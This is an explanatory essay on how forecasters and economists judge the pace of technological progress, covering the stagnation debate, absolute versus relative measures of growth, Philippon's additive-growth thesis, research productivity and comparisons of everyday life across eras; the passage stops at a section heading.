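# How forecasters judge the pace of technological progress across decades

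## What it means to say that technology moved fast

The pace of technological progress is how much technology changes in a given stretch of time. Historians and economists use the idea to compare eras, such as whether the years from 1950 to 2000 brought more change than the years from 1900 to 1950. Forecasters need it too, because most predictions about 2050 start from some estimate of how quickly things have been changing. The pace has no agreed unit. Someone who says technology moved faster in one half-century than in another may be thinking of inventions, engine power, prices, incomes or how astonished people were at the time, and these do not always change together.

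### Stagnation and acceleration

The liveliest debate concerns the decades since about 1970. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, believes that progress slowed then in almost everything except computing. In *The End of the Future* (2011), he gave travel as his clearest example. He argued that it got faster for centuries, with ships, then trains, then cars and aircraft, but that the trend reversed when Concorde, the supersonic airliner, left service in 2003. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, summed up the complaint in the slogan "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to the old length limit of a Twitter post. The thesis takes its name from the economist Tyler Cowen's book *The Great Stagnation* (2011), which argues that, apart from the internet, material life is not so different from life in 1953, since people still drive cars, use refrigerators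 and turn on the light switch.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of industry, at first doubted that technological progress had slowed, but changed his mind while drawing up a timeline of inventions. In *Technological stagnation*, published by The Roots of Progress, he writes that manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, medicine and communications all changed fundamentally between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. By his rough count, only computing and communications have changed fundamentally since then.

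The claim is narrower than the word "stagnation" suggests. In The Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation*, Crawford uses the word to mean a slowdown from the peak of about a hundred years ago, with growth still well above its level before the Industrial Revolution. He applies it only to advanced countries at the technological frontier, and notes that the last fifty years have been fantastic for India and China. Thiel makes similar qualifications. In a June 2025 interview, excerpted in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he said that progress had slowed but not stopped, and that he had always made an exception for "the world of bits".

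Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, argues in the site's *Technology over the long run* (2023) that technology now changes extraordinarily fast. For most of history, he writes, the tools people knew as children were still the central ones when they were old, whereas recent generations have grown used to technologies that nobody could have imagined in their youth. His timeline puts the first stone tools 3.4 million years ago and the control of fire 2.4 million years later, but only 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the Moon landing.

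Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, goes much further. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. But he argues that each technology builds on earlier ones and climbs more steeply than they did, so the series as a whole never levels off. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In 2001 he wrote that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of that time. If the first decade counts for 20 years of progress at the starting rate, the next for 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, the total is 20,460. This calculation leaves open what a "year of progress" consists of.

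Other critics of the stagnation thesis emphasize the accumulation of smaller gains. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* offers an admittedly speculative explanation: progress looks like stagnation when many sectors climb their own S-curves at different speeds. Overall progress seems to pause until the sectors begin to reinforce one another. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) rejects Thiel's conclusion but agrees with him that regulatory inertia and the risk of lawsuits have held back some kinds of innovation.

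Some of these writers disagree less than they seem to. Roser compares the present with the whole human past. Crawford compares it with the decades around 1900, and in a later chapter for The Roots of Progress he agrees that growth has accelerated over the long run. Progress in the last fifty years could easily have been slower than from 1875 to 1925 and still far faster than in any fifty years before 1800. Roser does describe a continuous acceleration, but a timeline of more than three million years can't show whether technology moved faster in one half of the twentieth century than in the other. His best example, the progress from the first aeroplane to the Moon landing, ended in 1969, which even fits the view of Thiel, who also treats the Apollo missions as a culmination. Kurzweil's view is harder to reconcile with that of the stagnation camp, because his law requires every decade to bring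 more progress than the one before.

### An old feeling

People have long felt that they live in an age of unprecedented change. In 1900 the American historian Henry Adams kept returning to the Great Exposition in Paris until it closed in November, drawn by its hall of dynamos, forty-foot electrical generators that ran almost silently. In *The Dynamo and the Virgin*, a chapter of his autobiography, Adams describes himself lying in the gallery of machines with "his historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". X-rays and radium also unsettled him. He thought that in the seven years since 1893 humanity had passed into a universe with "no common scale of measurement with the old", so he resolved to measure the new forces by their attraction on his own mind. Most people who call their own time fast are likewise judging new technology by its effect on them.

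Adams later tried to be more exact. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Fisher and Severini report that he went on to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a date that has now passed.

Others felt the same shock before and after Adams. He remarked that Columbus had stood the world on its head around 1500, and that Copernicus and Galileo had broken professors' necks around 1600. The futurist Alvin Toffler wrote in 1970 that the change then under way was probably bigger and deeper than the industrial revolution. Other writers have complained of stagnation. Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* quotes the management thinker Peter Drucker, who wrote in 1967 that economic development had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913, with growth still coming from industries that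 were already mature or maturing that year.

*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, compares Toffler's claims with near-identical ones from the 2010s and concludes that today's sense of acceleration deserves little trust. That seems right, though a recurring feeling can sometimes be correct. Adams had his shock in the middle of the period from 1867 to 1914, which the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, as The Scholar's Stage recounts, calls "history's most remarkable discontinuity". By Thiel's dating, Toffler wrote just as the slowdown began, and Drucker was complaining about decades that Thiel counts as a time of acceleration. Witnesses' impressions are a poor way to rank eras, because people have reported upheaval both in fast periods and at the start of a slow one, and sterility in a fast one.

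### Four things called progress

A better measure of progress has to specify what it measures, because the word "progress" covers at least four things. *Performance* is what the best available device can do, such as its top speed, brightness, or calculations per second. *Cost* is what people pay for a given service, such as an hour of light or a trip across an ocean, whatever machine supplies it. *Spread* is how many people use the technology. *Effect* is how much the technology changes their lives or the output of the economy.

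How much air travel has progressed depends on whether one measures performance, cost, spread or effect on passengers. Performance rose steeply and then stopped improving. In 1920 builders still made most aircraft from wood and fabric; by 1970 most airliners had jet engines and flew at around 600 miles per hour, and today's fly slightly slower. Cost has improved much more since 1970, as flying has become cheaper (and safer as well). Spread has improved even more, because flying has gone from a luxury for the rich to an ordinary form of transport. The effect depends on the passenger. An Eastern European family that drove twelve hours to the Yugoslav coast in 1980 may now fly to Turkey or the Canary Islands, but an American executive who already flew everywhere in 1970 has gained little and waits longer at security. Thiel finds stagnation because he judges by speed, while a tour operator judging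 by seats sold would find a boom.

Performance and effect also differ in computing, but here performance rises more than effect. ITIF points out that a computer that runs twice as fast is better than the old one but not twice as valuable, because it mostly does the same jobs a little quicker. The slogan that made flying cars famous has a similar problem. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation* lists reasons other than stalled technology that may explain why they are missing, including heavy batteries, the lack of a regulatory framework and the possibility that they would not be worth the money.

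The four measures can also assign the same technology to different eras. Smil dates electric motors, internal combustion engines and synthetic ammonia by their invention, nearly all of which took place before the First World War. In The Scholar's Stage, the essayist Tanner Greer concludes that the 1950s were less an age of new inventions than the time when inventions from generations earlier finally reached ordinary people. Measuring by invention therefore ranks the decades before 1914 first, while measuring by spread credits much of the same machinery to the middle of the century.

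### Basic terms

Two people who agree on what to measure can still disagree about how much it changed. *Absolute change* is the amount by which a quantity rises or falls, in its own units. *Relative change* is the factor or percentage by which it changes. When Twitter raised its limit from 140 characters to 280, the absolute change was 140 characters and the relative change was 100%.

*Exponential growth* means growth by the same factor in every equal period. The number of motor vehicles in the United States came close to growing this way for a while. According to the census figures that ITIF cites, Americans had about 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926, a 2,750-fold increase. The average doubling time was about two years and three months, not far from the 18 to 24 months of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for the growth of computing power. That rate could not continue,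 since another 24 years of it would have put more than 30 billion vehicles on American roads by 1950. Growth that looks exponential in its early decades is often the lower half of an S-curve.

A *logarithmic scale* is a way of drawing such growth. It gives equal distances to equal factors, so that the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000, and steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. On an ordinary scale the same growth appears as a long flat stretch followed by a cliff. (A quantity that grows by a fixed amount each year does the reverse, running straight on an ordinary scale and bending over on a logarithmic one.)

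An *incremental improvement* makes an existing kind of product better, as when this year's smartphone improves on last year's. A *transformative technology* changes how a society lives or produces, as electric power did. Because transformative technologies are defined by their effect, a technology can be very new without being transformative, and a long enough series of incremental improvements may add up to a transformation.

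### The choices behind a verdict

Anyone who says technology moved faster in one era than another has chosen what to measure, on what scale, and from what point in time. Observers of AI already differ over what to measure. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, told Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the frontier of AI is accelerating very fast but that companies will take a while to deploy it. He was judging performance and adoption separately, and he could be right about both.

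The same forecast can sound small or large depending on whether it is stated in absolute or relative terms. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports on a keynote in which Cowen argued that human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to a rise in economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. That is an increase of half a percentage point, but it makes growth a quarter faster. The economy would double in 28 years instead of 35, and after fifty years it would be 3.4 times its starting size instead of 2.7.

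The vantage point matters because an era's inventions keep spreading after it ends, and because nobody can see how a current trend will turn out. Cowen predicted around 2011 that the stagnation would end within twenty years, once institutions had learned to put the internet at their centre. In Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (December 2020), he thought it was almost certainly over in biomedicine but was less sure about the rest. Crawford asks whether the slowdown will turn out to be a blip that future historians barely notice on their charts or the start of a historic reversal, since the two look alike to people living through them.

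A forecaster who extends "the past rate" of progress has already chosen what to measure before making a prediction. In 1964 *Popular Science* asked on its cover who would fly its readers at 2,000 miles per hour. The editors were extending a real trend in top speed, but at that point the price of a seat was the better guide to how flying would change.

Forecasts about AI involve the same choices, with far more at stake. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* traces part of the gap to the stretch of history that each side extends. Many economists extend the steady growth of 2 to 3% a year since the Second World War. The other side extends a much longer record, in which growth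 sped up as more people produced more ideas and those ideas supported more people.

More argument does not seem to close the gap. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records, and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The organisers shared each side's reasoning with the other and rewarded participants for understanding it. The median AI expert's estimate began and ended at 25%, while the median superforecaster's fell from 5% to 2.5%. The article, written by a sceptic about explosive growth, attributes the disagreement to starting beliefs that come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI.

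## Relative and absolute change: how the scale decides the answer

Suppose a quantity changes from x₀ to x₁ over T years. Its absolute rate of change is (x₁ − x₀)/T, the average amount it gains each year. Its relative rate is ln(x₁/x₀)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. When growth is slow, the relative rate is close to the annual percentage change. Using logarithms also makes it easy to combine successive periods, because their values of ln(x₁/x₀) can be added.

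If output per hour worked rises from 10 to 20 over 35 years and from 20 to 30 over the next 35, it gains 10 in each period, or about 0.29 a year, so the absolute pace is steady. The relative pace slows, because output doubles in the first period, growing about 2.0% a year (ln(2)/35), but rises by only half in the second, growing about 1.2% a year (ln(1.5)/35). A historian could correctly describe this record as either steady or slowing, depending on the scale.

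The two scales can even lead to opposite conclusions. To keep growing at 2.0% a year, output per hour would have had to reach 40 by the end. If it had reached 35, growth would have sped up in absolute terms (a gain of 10, then of 15) but slowed down in relative terms (2.0% a year, then 1.6%). The same is true of any final value between 30 and 40. Below 30 both scales show a slowdown, and above 40 both show an acceleration, so a ranking of two eras is much more reliable if it holds on both scales.

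The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Someone who expects the next 35 years to add another 10 will predict 40. Someone who extends the latest growth rate of 1.2% will predict 45, and someone who thinks that rate was a temporary slowdown from a normal 2.0% will predict 60.

### Does productivity grow by amounts or by percentages?

Economists have mostly assumed that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a fixed percentage each year, but Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that it grows by a fixed amount. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In the standard equation he uses, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), Y is output, A is TFP, K is capital, L is hours worked and α is about 0.3. After τ years, A becomes A(1 + g)^τ in the usual model, where g is the yearly growth rate, and A + bτ in Philippon's, where b is the yearly increase.

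Exponential and linear models are hard to tell apart over short periods. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), a follow-up to the first paper, gives a rough calculation. Starting from 1 and growing at 2% a year, an exponential reaches 1.221 after ten years, while a straight line with the same initial growth reaches 1.200. If the measurements are off by about 1%, that gap is barely large enough to notice. After fifty years, the exponential reaches 2.72 and the straight line reaches 2.00.

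Philippon therefore judges the models by how well they forecast rather than how well they fit past data. He fits both to American data from 1947 to 1983, where they look equally good, and extends them to 2019. The linear model stays close to actual TFP, while the exponential model overshoots. With the 1947 level set at 1, American TFP rose by about 0.0245 a year over the whole period. That was growth of 2.45% at the start, but forty years later TFP had roughly doubled, so the same increase was only about 1.2%. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s is the decline in percentage growth that occurs when TFP rises by a constant amount each year, and it looks like a slowdown only if one expects a constant percentage.

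He then ran a broader test on 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, making ten-year forecasts from the trend up to each date. The linear model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were on average 30% to 60% larger. Some slowdowns still appear when growth is measured in absolute amounts. In units of the 1947 American level, the euro area's yearly gain fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American gain rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027.

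Steady gains in TFP do not imply steady gains in income, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to install more capital. In the long run, output per hour in Philippon's model rises in line with A^(1/(1−α)). With α at 0.3, if TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour goes from 1 to about 2.7 to about 4.8. The second step adds more than the first (2.1 compared with 1.7) but is a smaller proportional increase (a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.7). As in the worked example, growth accelerates when measured in amounts and slows when measured in percentages. If Philippon is right, this pattern should be normal in rich countries.

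The choice between exponential and linear growth makes a large difference to forecasts. Philippon compares predictions of American GDP in 2060, holding population constant. The exponential model puts it at twice the 2020 level, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times. The linear model puts it at 1.59 times, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. Jones and colleagues conclude that if future generations will not be much richer than the present one, there is less reason to leave them the costs of climate policy.

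Philippon finds that the yearly increment in TFP jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so a single straight line can't describe several centuries. He links the last two jumps to industrial revolutions. For the years before 1890 he uses a proxy built from British GDP per head. In the United States, with the 1890 level set at 1, TFP rose by 0.017 a year until 1933 and by 0.057 a year after that. At those rates, it rose by about 1.5 between 1900 and 1950 and by about 2.9 between 1950 and 2000, so the second half of the century was nearly twice as fast in absolute terms. In relative terms the first half was faster, at about 1.7% a year against 1.4%.

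Philippon argues that new ideas add to productivity rather than multiply it. Economists often defend exponential growth with the example of the microscope, which helps researchers make further discoveries. Philippon replies that exponential growth requires those discoveries to help in building better microscopes, and so on without end. If a microscope leads to new molecules, and the molecules only improve health, the chain ends there. He also argues from a thought experiment. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, American GDP would now be about twice as large under the exponential model, but only about 15% larger under the linear one. He finds the doubling implausible. Many readers will agree, but this is an appeal to intuition, and someone who believes that early inventions compound could accept the larger figure.

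### The replies to Philippon

Ege Erdil's *Report likelihood ratios* tests how strongly the data favour linear over exponential growth. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other. For the United States since 1954, Erdil got a ratio of about 50 in favour of linear growth, which is strong evidence. But year-to-year swings in the growth rate have also become smaller since then, and a linear model reproduces this automatically because a shock of constant size is a smaller percentage of a larger total. When Erdil let the swings shrink over time in both models, the ratio fell to about 1.56, which would raise the probability of the linear model from 50% to only 61% for someone who started at even odds. On the long British series, with the same number of breaks in both models, the exponential model did far better, though Erdil warned that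 his fitting procedure might have failed there.

A separate objection is that a line with breaks can fit almost anything. A commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a post about Philippon's paper, pointed out that two joined straight lines have four adjustable numbers, while an exponential has two. He simulated 133 years of exponential growth at 0.7% a year, with realistic noise, and found that the joined lines consistently fitted the data better than an exponential did. This damages the historical part of Philippon's case, because he located the breaks using the whole record. It does less damage to the forecasting tests, which used only information available at the time.

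In *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a post on The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford finds the evidence for recent decades compelling but objects that growth over the long run seems to have been faster than exponential. To match that record, the jumps would have to become larger and more frequent. Philippon suggests only that a new jump has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring in any year, which gives no reason for jumps to become more frequent. Crawford also asks why computers have not produced a jump, or whether that jump is still to come.

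The 2026 paper partly addresses this. Jones and colleagues initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight, then adjusted the weights according to how well each model forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The data up to 1960 did little to settle which model was better. After that, the weight on the linear model rose to nearly 100%, apart from a dip in the 2000s. It ended there even when they allowed volatility to change over time, which addressed Erdil's main point. The linear model also did better in almost all of the 23 countries. The result for China, where growth jumped around 1980, was unclear.

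The same researchers found that professional forecasts of American productivity were much closer to the linear model than to the exponential one. That may only be because forecasters lowered their predicted percentage growth rates as growth disappointed them. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't rule out growth that curves upward more gently than an exponential. A constant percentage growth rate therefore looks like a poor description of TFP in rich countries since the war, and a straight line looks like a good approximation, but the evidence doesn't justify extending either for another century.

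Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) raised similar doubts about output per head. In *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, they compared linear and exponential models for 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013 and concluded that the widespread belief in exponential growth is doubtful. They mention two earlier studies with similar results, one of which found linear growth in total output in 15 of 20 countries, though with less rigorous methods. They trace the belief to growth theories, in which holding the rates of savings, depreciation and technical change constant produces exponential growth whatever the data look like. Governments then assume exponential growth in their projections of debt and pensions.

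Both lines of research find that percentage growth has been falling, but they differ on the shape of the curve. If TFP grows linearly, output per hour should curve upward as capital accumulates, so output per head can grow linearly only if something else, such as shorter working hours, offsets that upward curve.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, a constant number of researchers will produce ever smaller percentage gains. This decline in percentage gains is one of the best-known findings in the economics of innovation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the economic growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

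The best example of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Doubling the transistors on a chip about every two years means growth of ln(2)/2, or about 35% a year. That rate held for nearly half a century, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it as in the early 1970s. The growth rate per researcher therefore fell 18-fold, or by about 6.8% a year. Research productivity in crop yields fell by about 5% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth had fallen by a little under half, which implies a 41-fold decline in research productivity.

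Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on measuring the output of research in percentages. They call the question of what units to measure ideas in "troublesome", define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and admit that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows that whether research productivity rose or fell can depend on how it is defined. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, each researcher was about 64,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971, because the count was rising about 1.16 million times as fast with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea instead adds a fixed percentage, the same data show an 18-fold fall in productivity.

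They also give a made-up example about wheat. A field yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970, and the yield grows by 3% that year. Growth then slows gradually to 2% in 2010, while the number of researchers stays the same. If growth is measured in percentages, research productivity has fallen by a third. But the yield is much higher by 2010, so 2% growth adds 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 in 1970. Measured in bushels, research productivity has risen by 80%.

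Another criticism is that Bloom and colleagues did not keep to one scale. For medicine they counted years of life saved, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. For crops they used percentages, although yields had also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues point out that if researchers choose whichever scale makes past progress look constant, the output of ideas is constant by construction, and research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

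Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because exponential growth has raised living standards. They added that if a field's productivity grows only by constant amounts while research effort multiplies, exponential growth there is clearly getting harder to achieve. They seem to be right about that, and even their critics find it implausible that the number of researchers needed to double chip density has stayed constant. But the growing difficulty of exponential growth does not show that a typical researcher today has fewer or worse ideas than one in 1970. Counting transistors would not show the opposite either, because the thousand transistors that once made up a good part of a chip would be imperceptible on a modern one.

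### Scales with and without a true zero

Transistors, bushels and dollars are measured on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, so both differences and ratios between values are meaningful. An *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a change from about 283 to 293, an increase of 3.5%. Percentage growth on an interval scale is meaningless because it depends on the arbitrary position of the zero.

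Many measures of progress do not meet even that standard. They are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without fixing the distances between them. Test scores matter as a measure of ability, and in that role they are ordinal too. The number of correct answers is a count with a true zero, but how it relates to ability depends on which questions the examiner chose.

Suppose a student scores 50 out of 100 one year and 75 the next. If we add fifty questions so easy that the student gets them all right both times, the scores become 100 and 125 out of 150, or 67% and 83%. The gain shrinks from 25 percentage points to 17, and the relative improvement from 50% to 25%, though the student has learned the same amount. No share of easy questions is the correct one for measuring the true gain. Adding easy questions affects the size of the gap between the two results but not their order.

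The same problem affects claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down. These claims require a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, and no existing measure of AI capability provides one. For the same set of models, the length of task they can complete may rise ever more steeply while an index built from their test scores rises in a nearly straight line. If task length doubles with each new model, the latest model adds more length than all its predecessors combined, as happens with any quantity that doubles, but it would be strange to believe the same of capability.

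Forecasters who agree on a measure can still disagree about the shape of its growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve to task-length data that others read as exponential. As with Philippon's data up to 1983, a curve's good fit to past data is weak evidence that future data will follow it.

### Scores with a ceiling

Percentage scores also can't go above 100. A system that improves from 50% to 75% on a test gains 25 points, while one that improves from 90% to 95% gains only 5. Yet both have halved their error rates, from 50% to 25% and from 10% to 5%.

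Statisticians often use a third measure, the *log-odds*. The odds are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 75% the odds are 3 and the log-odds are about 1.10. Going from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19, which adds about 0.75 to the log-odds.

| Measure | From 50% to 75% | From 90% to 95% |
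|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 25 | 5 |
| Relative increase in score | 50% | 5.6% |
| Relative fall in errors | 50% | 50% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.10 | 0.75 |

Depending on the scale, the first improvement is five times as large as the second, nine times as large, the same size, or about one and a half times as large. Log-odds have the advantage of treating both ends of the scale alike. Doubling the success rate near the bottom, as from 1% to 2%, adds about 0.70, and so does halving the error rate near the top, as from 99% to 99.5% success. But an analyst who uses log-odds to measure ability assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in skill, and the data seldom show whether that is true.

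The purpose of the score is a better guide. Suppose a job has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and all ten must succeed. Raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 75% raises the chance of finishing the job from 0.1% to 5.6%. Raising it from 90% to 95% raises that chance from 35% to 60%. For someone who needs the job done, the 5-point gain is far more valuable than the 25-point gain. If each step were useful on its own, as when each correct answer saves one phone call, the 25-point gain would be five times as valuable as the 5-point gain.

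### Choosing a scale

Absolute amounts are the right measure when each unit gained has the same value wherever it comes in the series. An hour saved on a journey is worth about the same to a traveller whether the trip used to take ten hours or five. Even then, progress can look steady when measured by speed but slowing when measured by time saved. A 3,000-mile flight takes ten hours at 300 miles per hour, five hours at 600 and three hours and twenty minutes at 900. Both increases in speed are 300 miles per hour, but the first saves five hours and the second only an hour and forty minutes.

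Relative change avoids this problem because doubling the speed halves the time, and the formula gives the same rate for both, apart from the sign. It also suits prices, because a price that fell by a constant amount every year would eventually drop below zero, while one that falls by a constant percentage never does.

Ratios are also right when gains compound, as they do when people reinvest interest or use better tools to make better tools. Philippon and his critics disagree about whether technology as a whole works this way, so choosing a percentage scale at the outset assumes part of the answer. Ratios may also suit the way people value gains, which may depend on how much they already have. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. In that case, the move from 10 to 20 in the first example adds 0.69 to well-being, and the move from 20 to 30 adds 0.41. If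 income kept rising by the same amount each period, well-being would rise by less each time.

Life expectancy is a good candidate for measuring in absolute terms, since an extra year is presumably worth about as much to someone who would have died at 75 as to someone who would have died at 50. Guzey and colleagues calculate that American life expectancy rose by 0.38 years annually from 1900 to 1949 and by 0.18 from 1950 to 2010. The increase was thus about twice as fast in the earlier period, and the difference is even larger in percentage terms because life expectancy started from a lower level.

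But a scale that suits the benefit of medical research may not reflect the effort it takes. The risk of dying rises steeply with age, so Guzey and colleagues think each further year of life probably takes more ideas than the last. When they used a logarithmic formula to account for this, their estimate of medical research productivity was slightly higher in 2006 than in 1975.

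## Comparing everyday life in different eras, and what people notice

The most common way to compare eras is to imagine someone from one period waking up in another, list the objects and habits that would puzzle them, and rank the periods by how bewildered they would be. This method is vivid and quick, needs no data series, and includes changes that economic statistics handle badly. But the writer chooses the list and has to guess how the visitor would react.

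### Visitors, kitchens and offices

The physicist Tom Murphy makes a careful version of this comparison in *You Call this Progress?*, on Do the Math. He imagines moving one person from 1885 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2015, each 65 years forward. The first encounters cars, aircraft, radio, television, electric ranges and the atomic bomb, and has no idea what most of them are. The second takes a mobile phone for a telephone without a cord and a computer for an interactive television, and finds only satellite navigation magical. Murphy thinks it obvious that the first person would be more confused, and concludes that the pace of major breakthroughs has declined.

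Murphy grants that computers and the internet have transformed life, but he classes them, along with mobile phones and GPS, as refinements because their foundations existed before his birth in 1970. The same rule would reduce the progress credited to the earlier period. Robert Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) dates both electric light and a workable internal combustion engine to late 1879, so by Murphy's rule the car of 1950 was a refinement of an engine that already existed in his first visitor's day. Murphy judges the years before 1950 by how much they would surprise a visitor, but his own lifetime by when the underlying technologies were invented. Using either standard throughout might still favour the earlier period, though by less than his lists suggest.

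The economist Paul Krugman compares eras by imagining people in the kitchens of earlier decades. In remarks that Athwart History's *Krugman and Stross* (2009) quotes, he says that a person of today would find a 1950s kitchen a little pokey but would know what to do in it. Someone from the 1950s might just manage in a kitchen of 1909, and someone from 1909 would be helpless in one of 1859. By this comparison, kitchens changed most between 1859 and 1909 and least after the 1950s.

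Imagining a visitor from the past helps us judge how surprising new technology is, while imagining someone sent back helps us judge how much people have come to depend on it. The two can differ. Someone from 1950 might well take a smartphone for a telephone, as Murphy supposes, but someone from 2015 who went back to 1950 would lose the phone's maps, messages and photographs, along with its access to most of the world's reference works.

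Krugman has also written that life in America changed "immensely" more between 1918 and 1957 than it has since. Tyler Cowen quotes him with approval in Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011). Cowen says he still cooks in a 1950s kitchen himself and uses the microwave reluctantly. He also cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who counts only three revolutionary kitchen appliances in eighty years: the dishwasher, the garbage disposer and the microwave oven.

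*The Office Test* (2011), a reply published the same month, looks at a different room, the office. It observes that an office probably had slide rules, a typewriter, a desk and a phone throughout the years from 1918 to 1957, whereas by 2011 it had computers. By that comparison, offices changed far more in the later period. But Phil, who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compared 1910–1960 with 1964–2014 and found far more change overall in the first period. He remarked that he now works on a computer instead of a pad and slide rule, but that his office is otherwise much like his father's in 1967. How large that change seems depends on how much of the job the computer does.

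A whole home is a broader sample than a kitchen. In a review of Gordon's later book on American growth, carried by Business Standard, Krugman imagines walking into a 1940s apartment with plumbing, a gas range, a refrigerator and a telephone. He writes that we would be annoyed by the lack of television and internet, but not horrified or disgusted. He is surely right about the apartment, but horror and disgust are reactions to dirt, cold and smell, so a test that relies on them will always rate sanitation above information.

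Writers who draw up these lists from memory also get things wrong. The columnist Megan McArdle, defending the modern kitchen against Krugman and Cowen, claimed that kitchens in 1953 had no blenders, stand mixers or electric drip coffee makers. Balloon Juice replied that she was right about the drip coffee makers, which arrived in the 1970s, but that electric vacuum coffee makers were already common. Murphy's list has blenders arriving before 1950. Phil, for his part, added a note to say that he had been wrong about indoor plumbing, which most Americans lacked in 1900. (Published lists of inventions have biases of their own, which come from what their compilers chose to record.)

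### Gordon's plumbing choice

Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, uses a choice between two options instead of a visitor. Under option A, you keep running water, indoor toilets and all the electronics of 2002, including a laptop that can reach Amazon, but you get nothing invented since. Under option B, you get everything invented in the following decade, including Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but you must carry water into the house and waste out of it, and walk to an outhouse at 3 a.m. in the rain. He presented this choice to several audiences, and they usually laughed because option A was clearly better.

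Gordon cites a survey from the 1880s which found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, or more than 190 pounds a day. Running water ended this work, and few later devices have removed so much hard labour from ordinary homes.

However, the choice is a lopsided comparison of eras, because it sets an invention that took decades to reach most homes against the additions of a single decade. Option A keeps the personal computer, the web, email and the mobile phone, so preferring it is almost no evidence of whether 1950–2000 brought more than 1900–1950. It would be fairer to ask whether people would give up running water or everything digital. Many would still keep the water, but the choice would probably seem less obvious.

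The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that millions of people have chosen option B. *The Post-Productive Economy*, in The Technium, describes large, well-built farmhouses in Yunnan, in south-west China, whose owners had mobile phones and social media accounts but no running water or even an outhouse. Gordon replied in a letter that Kelly had not compared prices. A phone is cheap, but a flush toilet is useless until somebody lays pipes and sewers to the neighbourhood. He added that option A allows the farmers' ordinary mobile phones, which existed in 2002.

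Gordon has the stronger argument, since a household cannot buy a sewer system by itself. But he doesn't explain why these families had no outhouses, which need no pipes and which they could easily have afforded. Some people evidently value sanitation less than an American lecture audience does. The answer also depends heavily on what people already have around them.

Gordon concedes that smartphones are worth more to their users than they cost, but he replies that the same was true of earlier inventions. By 1923 a Model T Ford cost 15% of average annual income, and it gave ordinary families, for the first time, the freedom to travel wherever they liked. If buyers of both products got much more than they paid for, the phone's extra value does not show that progress was faster in the recent period.

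### Gains inside familiar things

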